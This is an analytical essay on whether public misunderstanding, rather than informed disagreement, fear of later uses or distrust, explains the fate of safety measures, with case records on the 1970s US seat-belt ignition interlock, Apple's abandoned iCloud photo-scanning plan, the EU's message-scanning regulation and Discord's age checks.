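# How public misunderstanding of technical safety measures affects whether they survive

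## What counts as a misunderstanding, and what it means for a safety measure to survive

A technical safety measure is a feature that a company or a government adds to a product to prevent harm, such as a scanner that looks for illegal images or a check on a user's age. Such measures can annoy or alarm the people they affect, and companies and governments have withdrawn, delayed, renamed or rebuilt a number of them after public protest. The people responsible have often blamed a misunderstanding. In August 2021 Apple's head of software engineering, Craig Federighi, said that the company's plan to scan for images of child sexual abuse had "been widely misunderstood", as DW reported in *Apple rejects privacy claims over child abuse scanning tool*. Early in 2026 the chat service Discord admitted in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* that it had explained its plan for age checks badly. Better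 explanation could save useful measures if misunderstanding really is the problem, but it will do little if the objectors already understood the measures well enough.

Four kinds of measure have drawn this sort of dispute. On-device scanning, also called client-side scanning, checks content on the user's own phone or computer and is best known as a way to find images of child sexual abuse. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, such as checking an identity document, estimating age from the face or inferring it from account activity. Services use it to keep minors away from some material and features. A watermark is a signal that developers build into AI-generated content so that software can later detect its origin. A label is a notice to the audience that AI made or altered something, and it often relies on provenance metadata, which is information in a file about its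 creation and editing. In a chatbot refusal, a model declines a request that its developer considers dangerous. An over-refusal is the same response to a harmless request. Some operators also use safety routing, which automatically sends certain requests to a different, usually stricter, model.

### Four sources of opposition

Suppose a service asks its users to pass a facial age check. The software works out the user's age on the phone and sends the service only the word "adult" or "minor". Four people refuse. The first thinks the company will receive a picture of her face. She holds a *false belief*, meaning that the measure's documented design contradicts what she thinks it does now. The second knows how the check works but thinks adults should not have to prove their age to read a website. His objection is *informed disagreement*, because he describes the measure correctly and rejects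 the burden it imposes. The third does not object to the check as it stands, but she expects that once everyone has the software, some government will demand names as well as ages. She has a *fear of later uses*, the expectation that someone will extend the measure beyond its stated purpose. The fourth has read that the picture never leaves the phone and does not believe it. This is *distrust*, doubt that the operator is telling the truth or will keep its promises.

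These people look the same to the company because they all decline the check, and they might all sign the same petition. To help tell them apart, we can ask whether each person would still object after accepting every accurate technical statement about the measure. The woman who worried about her picture would no longer object. The man who dislikes proving his age still would, and so would the woman who expects a government to ask for more, since an accurate account of the present design doesn't guarantee what the next one will do.

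Distrust is harder to classify with this test. If the doubter accepted that the picture stays on the phone, he might well drop his objection, so he looks like someone with a false belief. But he has heard the explanation and doubts its source, so a clearer version from the same company gives him no new reason to believe it. An outside audit might, but it can only cover what the software does today, and he also doubts the company's promise about what it will do later.

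The test also relies heavily on the word "accurate". What counts as a false belief depends on what the operator discloses about how the measure works, whom it affects and how it fails. A wrong guess is hardly the user's fault when the disclosure is vague. If the disclosure is untrue, a user who appears to have misunderstood the measure may be right.

### The seat-belt interlock

Informed disagreement can end a safety measure even when false belief plays little part, and the clearest example comes from cars. From August 15, 1973, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required an ignition interlock in every new car that lacked airbags or automatic belts. A sensor detected when someone was sitting in a front seat, and the car would not start until that person had pulled out or buckled the belt. The person had to sit down first and then use the belt, because drivers had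 got around the buzzers of the previous two years by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them.

The interlock greatly raised belt use. Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, a study for NHTSA, sent observers to the roadside in 19 cities. In the last two months of 1974, 41% of the drivers and front passengers in 1974 cars were wearing both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 5% in 1973 cars. But the figure for 1974 cars had fallen from 64% in February, as drivers learned how to get round the device.

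The same study included telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars, and one question came close to applying the test directly. Interviewers first told each driver, correctly, that the system was "designed to prevent starting the engine unless the safety belt is fastened", and then asked for a general impression. Of these drivers, 59% had an unfavorable impression and 36% a favorable one. Even among drivers who said they usually wore both belts, and whom the interlock therefore inconvenienced very little, 41% disliked it. A third of all drivers reported that someone had disabled the system in their car, usually by unplugging the seat sensor, and in about half of those cases the driver had done it personally. Drivers who disabled the system that way are unlikely to have been much mistaken about what it did.

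Drivers who bypassed the interlock mostly said that it was inconvenient, that belts were uncomfortable, or that buckling up for short trips was a nuisance. Only 4% of all the drivers interviewed cited doubt about the value of belts. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly described the system accurately in print, called it ridiculous and said that she had bypassed her own. In the White House file *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), the Transportation Department advised that even critics of the interlock generally accepted the importance of belts. The statement drafted for President Gerald Ford's signature said that belts save lives but that forcing people to wear them is "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

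The case does involve some misunderstanding of seat belts. The idea that a short trip needs no belt is partly a mistake about risk, and *Buckling Up* (Transportation Research Board, 2004) cites a 1978 survey in which many people who did not wear belts thought the belts themselves were dangerous. But hardly anyone seems to have misunderstood the interlock.

House members, impressed by the volume of angry mail, soon voted 339 to 49 to kill the interlock requirement, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. In October 1974 Congress passed the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which barred any federal standard from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to comply. Carmakers could still fit interlocks, and dealers could disconnect them if the car's first buyer asked.

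### False positives and base rates

Some complaints about the interlock were about malfunctions rather than principle. Of the drivers Westefeld and Phillips interviewed, 9% said the car would not start even after they had fastened the belt. That is a false positive, a case in which a measure wrongly flags an innocent item or person. Every measure that sorts people or content produces some false positives. Both sides of an argument can easily misjudge them, because the share of flags that are mistaken depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is.

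If a scanner catches 99% of illegal photos and wrongly flags one innocent photo in a thousand, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how many of the photos are illegal. In a million photos of which 100 are illegal, it flags 99 illegal photos and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only 9% of its flags are correct. In a million photos of which 100,000 are illegal, it flags 99,000 illegal photos and 900 innocent ones, so more than 99% of its flags are correct. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of illegal photos that the scanner catches and *f* the share of innocent photos that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

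So an operator can truthfully say that its scanner wrongly flags one innocent photo in a thousand, and a critic can truthfully reply that nine in ten flags will be wrong. The critic hasn't misunderstood the scanner, but someone who concludes that it will probably flag their own holiday pictures has, because it flags only about one photo in 900. How much harm a wrong flag does depends on what follows it, such as a second look by a human reviewer or a locked account.

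### What can become of a measure

Survival here means what became of a measure once people objected. There are seven possibilities.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn | The operator or a legislature ends the measure, before or after launch |
| Delayed | The operator puts off the launch |
| Redesigned | The measure stays, but works differently or affects different people |
| Renamed | The measure stays much as it was, under another name or description |
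| Made optional | Users can decline it or switch it off |
| Kept | The operator carries on in spite of the protest |
| Required by law | A government obliges operators to have it |

One measure can go through several of these, and can end up differently in different countries. The interlock began as a legal requirement, which Congress withdrew within about a year. NHTSA has noted that a later transportation law, MAP-21, again allowed carmakers to use interlocks to comply with federal standards.

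A measure may also have no effect while it is still officially in force. By the time Congress acted, a third of the drivers interviewed already had an interlock that didn't work. The Transportation Research Board makes the general point that if a device is so intrusive that people disable it, avoid buying it or campaign against it, its actual effect may fall to zero, whatever its potential. The record should therefore include usage as well as the official outcome.

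### The deficit model

Operators who blame a misunderstanding are relying, usually without naming it, on what scholars of science communication call the deficit model, the view that people oppose something because they lack knowledge and that more information will win them over. Ziman (1991), in *Public Understanding of Science*, was already criticizing accounts that put everything down to public ignorance. The National Academies, in *New Report Recommends Research Agenda for Effective Science Communication* (2016), called the model the most widely held view of what audiences need, and said it was wrong. The main objection, as the Rita Allen Foundation put it in its account of the same report, is that people also judge by their goals, needs, values and existing beliefs. Two people with the same facts can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being confused.

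The interlock fits the objection fairly well. The Transportation Research Board reports that campaigns in the late 1960s and early 1970s that relied only on advertising and the media did little to raise belt use. Westefeld and Phillips found no significant difference in belt use between drivers instructed by a dealer, drivers who had read the manual and drivers who had received no instruction. This result is weaker than it looks, because the instruction covered how to use the belt and drivers were not randomly assigned to receive it.

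Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, tested the deficit model and its rivals together quantitatively and found that knowledge clearly did matter to attitudes toward science, though in interaction with other factors. Ziman wanted scientists to do everything they could about public ignorance, and rejected only the idea that ignorance was the sole explanation. For each safety measure, then, it is an empirical question how much of the opposition correct information would remove.

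### Showing that a misunderstanding caused the outcome

A false belief about a safety measure can be widespread without affecting what happens to the measure, since many people misunderstand products they keep using without complaint. To show that a belief had an effect, one needs evidence that it was common, that it led people to act (to complain, cancel, switch the feature off or vote), and that correcting it would have changed the decision about the measure.

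The condition about the decision is the hardest to establish, because the people who decide have other reasons too. Even the interlock's repeal has competing explanations. NHTSA has attributed it to "consumer non-acceptance". Mother Jones (1977) credited car industry lobbyists, and reported that some congressional staff believed the Ford Motor Company had written the amendment. The magazine was attacking the industry and attributed the claim about Ford to unnamed staffers, and the survey clearly shows that the public disliked the interlock. Both pressures probably mattered. But if the lobbyists would have won anyway, the letters did not decide the matter. The same doubt arises whenever a company drops a measure during a protest while it also faces costs, lawsuits or technical trouble.

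Different kinds of evidence bear on different conditions. Case records, such as announcements, letters and laws, establish what happened in what order and who was pressing for what. They are weaker evidence of motive, since an executive has an obvious reason to say "they misunderstood us" rather than "they did not want it". Surveys can show how common a belief is and whether the people who hold it are the ones who object. They depend on honest answers, but researchers can sometimes check those answers. For example, 51% of the drivers whom Westefeld and Phillips interviewed said that they usually wore both belts, and roadside observers had also counted 51%.

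Experiments come closest to testing whether correcting a misunderstanding makes a difference. A researcher gives an accurate explanation to some people, chosen at random, and compares them with people who did not get it. But the result may not carry over to ordinary life, which is a problem for trials of any kind, as the interlock's history shows. The Transportation Research Board could find only one study that NHTSA had funded before imposing the rule, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, on about half of trips in cars with a buzzer and light, and on 56% in cars with an interlock. Yet a study of privately owned cars detected no effect from the buzzer and light. The Board suggests this is partly because people are less likely to tamper with a rental car than with their own. The rental drivers' answers to the researchers were a better forecast.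 A third of them said they would disconnect the system in a car of their own, and in 1974 about a third of owners reported that theirs had been disconnected.

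## Case record: Apple's photo scanning plan and message scanning in Europe

Apple never released the scanner that Craig Federighi said people had misunderstood, so there are no usage figures like those for the interlock. But anyone can compare the objections with the detailed description of the design that Apple gave within about a week of announcing the plan on August 5, 2021.

### How the scanner would have worked

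Apple designed the scanner to find copies of known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The scanner could not judge whether a new picture was abusive. Apple described the scanner briefly in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and more fully in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021).

The process began with a list of known child sexual abuse images. Apple could not make the list itself, because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organization in the United States that may legally hold such images. NCMEC and similar bodies abroad would supply a *perceptual hash* of each image, which is a number calculated from how the picture looks. Apple's method, NeuralHash, was designed to give the same number to a photo and its cropped, resized or black-and-white copies, and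 different numbers to different photos. A parent's own snapshot of a child in the bath would not be on the list and could match an image on it only by accident.

Apple would keep only the hashes that at least two organizations under different governments had submitted independently. It would then *blind* the list, meaning encrypt it so that nobody could read the hashes off a phone, and ship the same blinded list to every user inside the operating system.

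Before uploading a photo to iCloud Photos, the phone would calculate the photo's hash and compare it with the blinded list. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would hide the result from the phone. The phone would put the hidden result, the hash and a low-resolution copy of the photo into an encrypted *safety voucher*, then send the voucher to Apple with the photo.

Apple could not open any of an account's vouchers until the account had enough matching photos. The design relied on threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing. In Apple's example, a secret is split into a thousand pieces and any ten can rebuild it. Apple expected to set the scanner's threshold at 30 matching photos. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches in an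 account below the threshold.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers could open only the vouchers for the matching photos. The servers would check the low-resolution copies with a different hash, and an Apple employee would then look at the copies that matched again. If these copies showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could appeal.

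The system applied only to photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos. If a user had turned iCloud Photos off, the phone would not hash any photos. Apple also planned to start only in the United States.

Apple wrote that a user "need not trust Apple" to be confident that the system worked as advertised. That was fair for some parts of the design. The cryptography, if sound, kept Apple from opening vouchers below the threshold, and researchers could inspect the software on the phone. Other parts depended on Apple's promise to refuse any request to add other kinds of image to the list, or to have its reviewers report them. An auditor could check where the current list came from, but not what Apple would do under a future law.

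### Why Apple chose 30 matches

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that did not show abuse and got three false matches. It assumed a higher rate in its calculations, one false match per million photos. Apple described this margin as two orders of magnitude, although the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured rate.

At the assumed rate, a single match would be poor evidence. About one in ten libraries of 100,000 innocent photos would contain at least one false match. If Apple had reported people for single matches, it would have had the base-rate problem that affects any search for something rare.

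Requiring 30 matches changes the result enormously. If each photo's chance of a false match is independent of the others, the number of false matches follows the Poisson distribution. It gives the probability of exactly *k* rare events, when the average number is *λ*, as e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!. With *λ* = 0.1 and *k* = 30:

e^(−0.1) × 0.1³⁰ / 30! ≈ (0.905 × 10⁻³⁰) / (2.65 × 10³²) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁶³

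The chance of 31 or more matches adds almost nothing, so the chance of 30 or more is about 3 in 10⁶³. Apple promised only that the chance for any account would be below one in a trillion, or 1 in 10¹². On the same assumptions, a library would need nearly six million photos to reach that limit. This fits Apple's statement that it had allowed for libraries larger than any that existed.

Apple had less evidence about the innocent photos that people might worry about most. It tested the system on about 500,000 images of adult pornography and got no false matches, but that result is also consistent with a true rate of up to about six per million. Even at that rate, a library of 100,000 such photos would have only about 5 chances in 10⁴⁰ of reaching 30 matches.

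The assumption of independence is much more questionable than the error rate. The tiny number comes from multiplying the probabilities of 30 separate false matches, but photos in a real library are often related. People take bursts of nearly identical pictures, and NeuralHash is designed to give similar pictures the same number. If one frame in a burst matched by chance, the others would probably match too. A single accident could therefore produce 30 false matches, unless the software counted the burst as one photo.

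The calculation also does not cover images that someone has made to match. A malicious person could alter harmless pictures until their hashes equaled hashes on the list, then get 30 of them into a victim's library. Apple planned to guard against this with a second hash, intended to reject altered pictures, followed by a human reviewer. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, interpreted the second hash as a way to spare reviewers from seeing false matches. Critics who feared that random errors would cause many false reports were therefore probably wrong, but those who asked about deliberate attacks had identified a risk that the one-in-a-trillion figure did not include.

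### From announcement to withdrawal

Apple announced the scanner together with a separate feature, a nudity warning for children in its Messages app. The Markup reported that NCMEC called the move "a game changer". Senator Richard Blumenthal also welcomed it. An open letter against it gathered more than 7,500 signatures. In a leaked memo, NCMEC called the critics the "screeching voices of the minority".

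Apple replied with Federighi's interview and, on August 13, with its threat model review. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) presented the review as an attempt to address fears that governments would abuse the system for mass surveillance. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, the review's rule requiring hashes from more than one country and the decision to publish the threshold were both changes of plan. (Apple's first summary had mentioned "other child safety organizations" besides NCMEC, without requiring two.) Open Privacy's technical analysis, *Revisiting First Impressions*, noted that the review answered questions privacy specialists had been asking since the announcement. Some of what people had supposedly misunderstood in the first eight days was therefore information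 that Apple had not yet released.

The fuller account did not end the protest. On August 19, a coalition of civil society organizations urged Apple to abandon both features, in a letter hosted by the ACLU (2021). Apple postponed them on September 3, saying it wanted time to collect input and make improvements. It revised the Messages warning in November 2021 and dropped its photo scanning plan in December 2022, according to the list of earlier posts in developer Michael Tsai's blog post *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025).

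### What the critics objected to

Some people did get the design wrong. A writer for iMore complained in *Apple Child Safety & CSAM Detection* that people kept making mistakes about the basic technology, "unintentionally or deliberately". Anyone who thought that Apple would search every picture on a phone, or report parents for family snapshots, was wrong. The complaint does not show how common such beliefs were.

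The open letter is harder to classify because it expressed a fear of later uses. *An Open Letter Against Apple's Privacy-Invasive Content Scanning Technology*, in the copy published by Zeus News, warned that Apple's measures could turn a phone into a device "continuously scanning all photos and messages that pass through it" to report objectionable content to the police. It also called the plan a precedent. Under the 2021 design, the scanner would check only uploads to iCloud Photos, and the Messages feature would report nothing to the police, so the quoted words would be false as a description of that design. A hurried reader who missed the word "could" might have taken from the letter a false belief that its signatories did not hold.

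The letter also quoted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that Apple was "opening the door to broader abuses". For photo scanning, this fear has a fairly simple technical basis. The phone compares photos with a list that its owner cannot read, and the same software would work just as well with a list of protest posters. Under Apple's safeguards, anyone who wanted to misuse the list would need the cooperation of two organizations under different governments and of Apple's reviewers. That is a serious obstacle to secret misuse, but it is less of an obstacle to a government that openly passes a law requiring a different design. Apple's own summary included the sentence "Our efforts will evolve and expand over time." Apple was presumably referring to child protection in general, but the sentence would not have reassured anyone who already expected the scanning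 to spread.

Other critics objected to the scanner even if it worked as designed. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a group of cryptography and security researchers argued in a 2021 paper that on-device scanning amounts in practice to bulk interception spread across every device. People who hold this view object to searching everyone's devices without suspicion, and explaining the hashes or thresholds will not change their minds.

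Supporters of scanning also had an informed case. Apple argued that its method was more private than the usual scanning of photos on a company's servers, because it would learn nothing about the photos of anyone below the threshold. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organization, wrote in November 2025 that the technology for matching known images was effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. The two sides could accept the same technical description and still disagree, because Apple judged intrusion by what the company would learn about innocent people, which was almost nothing, while its critics judged it by what everyone's phone would become able to do.

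Distrust is the hardest of the four sources to find in the record. Apple promised to refuse government demands, but The Markup judged that Apple's efforts to reassure critics had so far failed. Some critics may have thought Apple was insincere, which is distrust. Others may have thought Apple meant what it said but would have to obey the law, which is closer to a fear of later uses.

Fear of later uses and informed disagreement are clearly the most common grounds for the published objections. But people who write open letters tend to know more than the average customer. If Apple was worried mainly about its customers, their mistakes about the plan may have mattered more than it appears from the letters.

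### Apple's reasons in 2023

In August 2023 a child safety group called the Heat Initiative was about to launch a campaign urging Apple to detect abuse images in iCloud. Its leader, Sarah Gardner, wrote to Apple and received a reply from Erik Neuenschwander, who had defended the scanning plan in 2021 as the company's head of privacy. Apple gave both letters to Wired.

In his reply, Apple (2023), Neuenschwander gave reasons much like those of the 2021 critics. He wrote that scanning everyone's privately stored data would "create new threat vectors for data thieves to find and exploit". It could also start a "slippery slope of unintended consequences", since scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". He also mentioned the risk of false positives, as Pixel Envy's *Apple Issues Statement Ahead of Heat Initiative Launch* (2023) noted.

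Apple had adopted almost all of its critics' argument about how scanning could later be used, including their metaphor of the door. In 2021 it had answered the same fear by promising to refuse government demands. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can intend to refuse such demands and still prefer not to invite them. But Apple now treated the likely pressure from governments as a reason not to scan at all.

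The concern about false positives is less consistent with Apple's earlier figure of one in a trillion. Neuenschwander may have had a different system in mind. He wrote about scanning "every user's privately stored iCloud content", whereas Apple had presented matching on the phone as a better alternative to scanning in the cloud. He did not concede that the 2021 design would have searched every photo on a phone, and that claim is still false.

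The letter is limited evidence of why Apple dropped the plan. Apple was answering a group that wanted more scanning, and it also used the letter to advertise "the best data security in the world". It may have dropped the plan to protect its reputation and found the principled reasons afterwards. Still, if Apple had considered the fear that scanning would be extended to other uses a simple misunderstanding, it probably would not have adopted that fear as its own argument two years later.

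### The nudity warning in Messages

Apple announced the Messages feature on the same day as the photo scanning plan, and the feature survived. It was designed for children's accounts, and a parent had to switch it on. Software on the child's phone would detect sexually explicit pictures, blur them, and have the child confirm before viewing or sending one. Parents of children under 13 could also choose to be notified whenever the child went ahead, and a second warning would tell the child about this beforehand. The feature would not send Apple any information or report anyone to the police.

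This software did judge new pictures, so mistakes were far more likely than with photo matching, but they would be less serious. A child would see a warning about a harmless picture, and at worst a parent would get a needless notification and could look at the picture on the child's phone.

The strongest objection was to notifying parents. New America, a US think tank, argued in *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* that the feature would probably flag the messages of LGBTQ+ youth more often, and that it could reveal their sexuality to their parents or expose them to abuse at home. This is informed disagreement, since the harm would occur when the feature worked as Apple intended. In its threat model, Apple did consider an abuser who forces a partner to use a child's account, and it relied on the warnings to protect the victim. But a warning does not help a child much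 when the danger is the parent the feature is meant to notify.

Before releasing the feature, Apple removed the notification to parents but kept the blurring and the warnings. In 2025 Tsai still described the feature, now called Communication Safety, as part of Apple's messaging service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument that such a system could spread to other content also applied to the revised version, but it did not stop the release.

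Any confusion caused by the joint announcement affected both features, so confusion alone does not explain why only one survived. The Messages feature probably survived because Apple could remove its most harmful part and still have something useful. Critics of photo scanning objected to the matching and reporting themselves, and removing those would have left no scanner. The two features also differed in other ways, most importantly in whether any information left the family, so this one comparison can't establish the cause.

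### Message scanning in Europe

Apple could drop its scanner because no law required one. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order online services to detect child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. The draft also covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. A service cannot scan these messages on its own servers, so it would have to scan them on the user's device. Opponents called the proposal "Chat Control".

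Campaigners, academics and several governments warned that the draft would lead to blanket surveillance, even of encrypted channels, as Pingen recounts in *CSAM Regulation* (2025). They were right that the draft covered encrypted channels. In 2023 the European Parliament took the position that authorities should issue scanning orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. Denmark tried to revive compulsory scanning in 2025, while it chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. It gave up in the autumn after several of those governments strongly opposed the plan.

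On November 26, 2025, the Council agreed on a position that left out compulsory detection and would let services keep scanning voluntarily. Reuters, in *EU states back away from forcing Big Tech to detect and remove* (2025), called this a victory for both US technology companies and anti-surveillance activists, and part of a wider pushback, led by President Donald Trump, against regulation. As with the seat-belt interlock, lobbying and public protest pushed in the same direction, and the record does not show how much each contributed.

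Even voluntary scanning needs special permission, because EU privacy law otherwise forbids services to search private messages. A temporary exemption dates from 2021, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo use it. On March 26, 2026, Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption lapsed on April 3. *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* (Agence Europe) reports that Catherine De Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, was gravely concerned about the effect on investigations. In July, Parliament and the Council restored the exemption until April 2028, but excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (CADE, 2026) reports that the Council said accepting this exclusion for now did not settle its position on the permanent law.

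By then both sides had moved far from the 2022 proposal. The Council opposed compulsory orders and wanted to let services scan anyone's unencrypted messages. Parliament wanted to keep compulsory orders but target them as narrowly as possible. Talks on September 29, 2026, failed over private chats, as Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). One compromise would have tied scanning to "search plans", a new term that even the German government's negotiators did not understand and that the public was unlikely to understand either.

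In *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), Rudl reports Parliament's terms as of late November: searches had to be aimed at individual users, approved by a judge, and limited to known material. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told him that any text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and would fail in court. The Council fears that services would find less abuse material than they do now if they could search only individual users. At a November meeting, Spain's representative said that Spanish civil society organizations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

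Which beliefs about this law are false has changed with the drafts. The name "Chat Control", as anoni.net observed, makes many people think of governments ordering apps to scan encrypted messages. That was a correct reading of the 2022 proposal, but it was wrong by late November 2026, when the negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. Then, on December 1, the French outlet Contexte published a leaked document. According to Markus Reuter in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026), Ireland, which now chairs the Council, had proposed removing the express protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on users' devices. People who had misdescribed the November draft still had good reason to fear that encrypted messages would come back into it.

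On the day of the leak, nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon untargeted scanning, as the campaigner Patrick Breyer reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). Important points were still unresolved when the member states' ambassadors met on December 2 to discuss their mandate for a final round of talks on December 8. If those talks fail, the temporary rules, which exclude encrypted messages, will stay in force until April 2028.

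## Case record: age checks on Discord and in chatbots

Discord announced worldwide age checks in February 2026, postponed them two weeks later and launched a revised version in September. It explained much the same measure both times, but far more carefully in September. If misunderstanding caused most of the February protest, the September launch should have gone much better. The details of the checks matter a lot, because methods range from revealing a person's name and face to revealing almost nothing.

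### How age checks work and how they fail

*Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, found that every existing method of checking age has problems with either accuracy or availability. A workable service therefore has to offer several methods.

In a *document check*, the user photographs an identity document and often takes a selfie to show that the document is theirs. An outside vendor usually reads the birth date and tells the service only whether the user is old enough. The vendor learns who the user is and which service they want to use, but not necessarily what they look at there. Rescorla and colleagues point out that no technical barrier stops the vendor and the service from combining their records, and that the user cannot check whether they do. The birth date is reliable, so the main failure is that the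 check shuts out people without a document, especially minors.

*Facial age estimation* predicts a person's age from a picture without trying to identify them. If the software runs on a vendor's server, the vendor receives the picture. Running it on the user's phone is more private because only the result has to leave the phone, but people who can install their own software may be able to bypass the camera and feed in a forged video.

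Facial age estimates are least useful near the age limit. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, cites a mean error of 3.08 years recorded by NIST, the US standards institute. If errors follow a bell curve centered on the true age, the standard deviation is 3.08 × √(π/2), or about 3.9 years. A service that accepts anyone who appears to be at least 18 would then admit about 40% of people who are exactly 17. Requiring an apparent age of 25, a safety margin known as Challenge 25, would cut that to about 2%, but it would also turn away about 78% of 22-year-olds and 10% of 30-year-olds. These figures are only illustrative, since real errors vary with the software and the face, but they show why a young adult who takes a face scan may well have to show a document too.

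*Inference from account activity* uses information that the service already holds, such as the age of an account or the hours when someone is active, so the user doesn't have to do anything. It reduces privacy because the service profiles everyone, including people who never want adult material. The software can mistake adults for teenagers or teenagers for adults when their online behavior is similar. A new account also has no activity to analyze, which is why Rescorla and colleagues consider this method better as a backup than as the main check.

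*Credential-based proofs* rely on a document or record that someone has already verified. A wallet app on a phone can hold a passport and share one fact from it, such as "over 18". The most private version uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The phone proves that it holds a valid credential with an early enough birth date, and the service never receives the date or the name. In a well-designed system, the service cannot link two visits by the same person, even with help from the credential's issuer. Few services use such systems yet, and, as with most other methods, an adult can still lend a minor the phone or the account.

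On the web, people can also use a VPN to appear to be in a country that requires no check. According to Rescorla and colleagues, no system could keep out all minors without blocking large numbers of adults. Two people who understand an age check equally well can therefore disagree about how many adults it should inconvenience.

### The February announcement

In 2025, attackers broke into the system of an outside company that handled Discord's customer support and accessed the government IDs, selfies and other sensitive information of roughly 70,000 users, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*. Earlier that year, a Discord spokesperson had said that the scan of an ID "is deleted upon verification", as Schneier (2025) quoted in *Age Verification Using Facial Scans*. Redact's *Discord Says Most Users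 Won't Need to Verify Their Age* reports that the attackers breached the manual backup to the age checks, not the automated system. The spokesperson's statement could therefore have been true of the automated checks without protecting people who went through support.

On February 9, 2026, Discord announced in *Discord Launches Teen Default Experience Globally* that all new and existing users would get settings suitable for teenagers from early March. Only users Discord had determined to be adults could unblur sensitive images, enter age-restricted servers (the separate communities that users set up) or change certain settings. The company said that users could choose facial age estimation or send an ID to a vendor. It then mentioned a new "age inference model" that would help identify adults "without always requiring users to verify their age". The original text included no estimate of how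 many adults would avoid verification this way.

Many people wrongly concluded that everyone would need a face scan or an ID to use Discord. Someone who did nothing would keep their account, friends, messages and voice chat. But it was natural to read the announcement as saying that every adult who wanted adult content would have to scan their face or show an ID. Only the sentence about the inference model contradicted that reading, and it was vague. Redact, which accepted Discord's later clarification, wrote that the original announcement had implied universal verification.

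Discord soon added a statement that it was "not requiring everyone" to complete a scan or upload an ID. Biometric Update reported in *Discord offers clarification on age assurance as users search for alternatives* that the clarification raised new questions about the age prediction system. Redact's objection was an informed one, since it accepted that most long-standing adult users would probably never see a prompt but objected that Discord would be profiling them anyway.

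The Electronic Frontier Foundation also described the plan correctly. It told readers that Discord might sort most adults automatically, then argued that age verification mandates lead to censorship and surveillance. But its headline called the verification "mandatory", which could have given a hurried reader a false belief, as could the open letter against Apple.

The protest was large, but nobody seems to have measured what the protesters believed. Windows Central reported in *Discord delays its global age verification update after widespread backlash* that searches for "Discord alternatives" rose by 10,000%. The figure reflects strong interest in leaving, but it is hard to interpret without a starting number. It also doesn't show why people wanted to leave, because those reacting to the 2025 breach would have typed the same words as those who expected a compulsory scan.

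### The leak and the Persona test

People who understood the new plan could still worry about the breach. Criminals had obtained sensitive documents that people had sent to Discord's support contractor. Discord replied that its age-check vendors had not been involved and that it no longer worked with the contractor. Both points are relevant, and some press accounts got the first one wrong. Slashdot's *Fury Over Discord's Age Checks Explodes After Shady Persona Test In UK*, for example, quotes an Ars Technica report that attributes the breach to "a former age check partner". But correcting that error does not remove the worry, because a user who fails an automated check may again have to send someone a document.

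A second worry concerned Persona, an identity verification company that also works for Roblox and Reddit. Discord ran a limited test with Persona in the United Kingdom in January 2026. It later required any partner offering facial age estimation to do it entirely on the user's device, and acknowledged that Persona "did not meet that bar". According to AdGuard's *Discord delays global age checks rollout after fierce pushback*, Persona could have stored data for up to seven days. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Ars Technica that the company had deleted verified users' data immediately.

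Sources disagree on whether Discord misled people. Ars Technica said the test contradicted Discord's earlier claims about storage and transparency. AdGuard saw no direct contradiction, because Discord had never promised to process all age-verification data on the device. AdGuard is right about ID documents, which always went to vendors. But Discord wrote on February 9 that video selfies "never leave a user's device", without excepting the test it had run a few weeks earlier. That sentence may have referred only to the coming worldwide system, but a British user who thought it described Discord's practice up to then would probably have been wrong.

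Some people also feared that the checks would spread to other kinds of content. Rescorla and colleagues point out that once a service can check ages for one category of content, extending the requirement to another needs no new technology.

### The delay and the 90% figure

On February 24, Discord's co-founder and chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, postponed the worldwide launch to the second half of the year. He took the blame for the false belief that all users would be scanned, but he also acknowledged informed disagreement and distrust. He wrote that many users thought "the right answer is not to do this at all", and that skepticism toward Discord and the technology industry was "earned".

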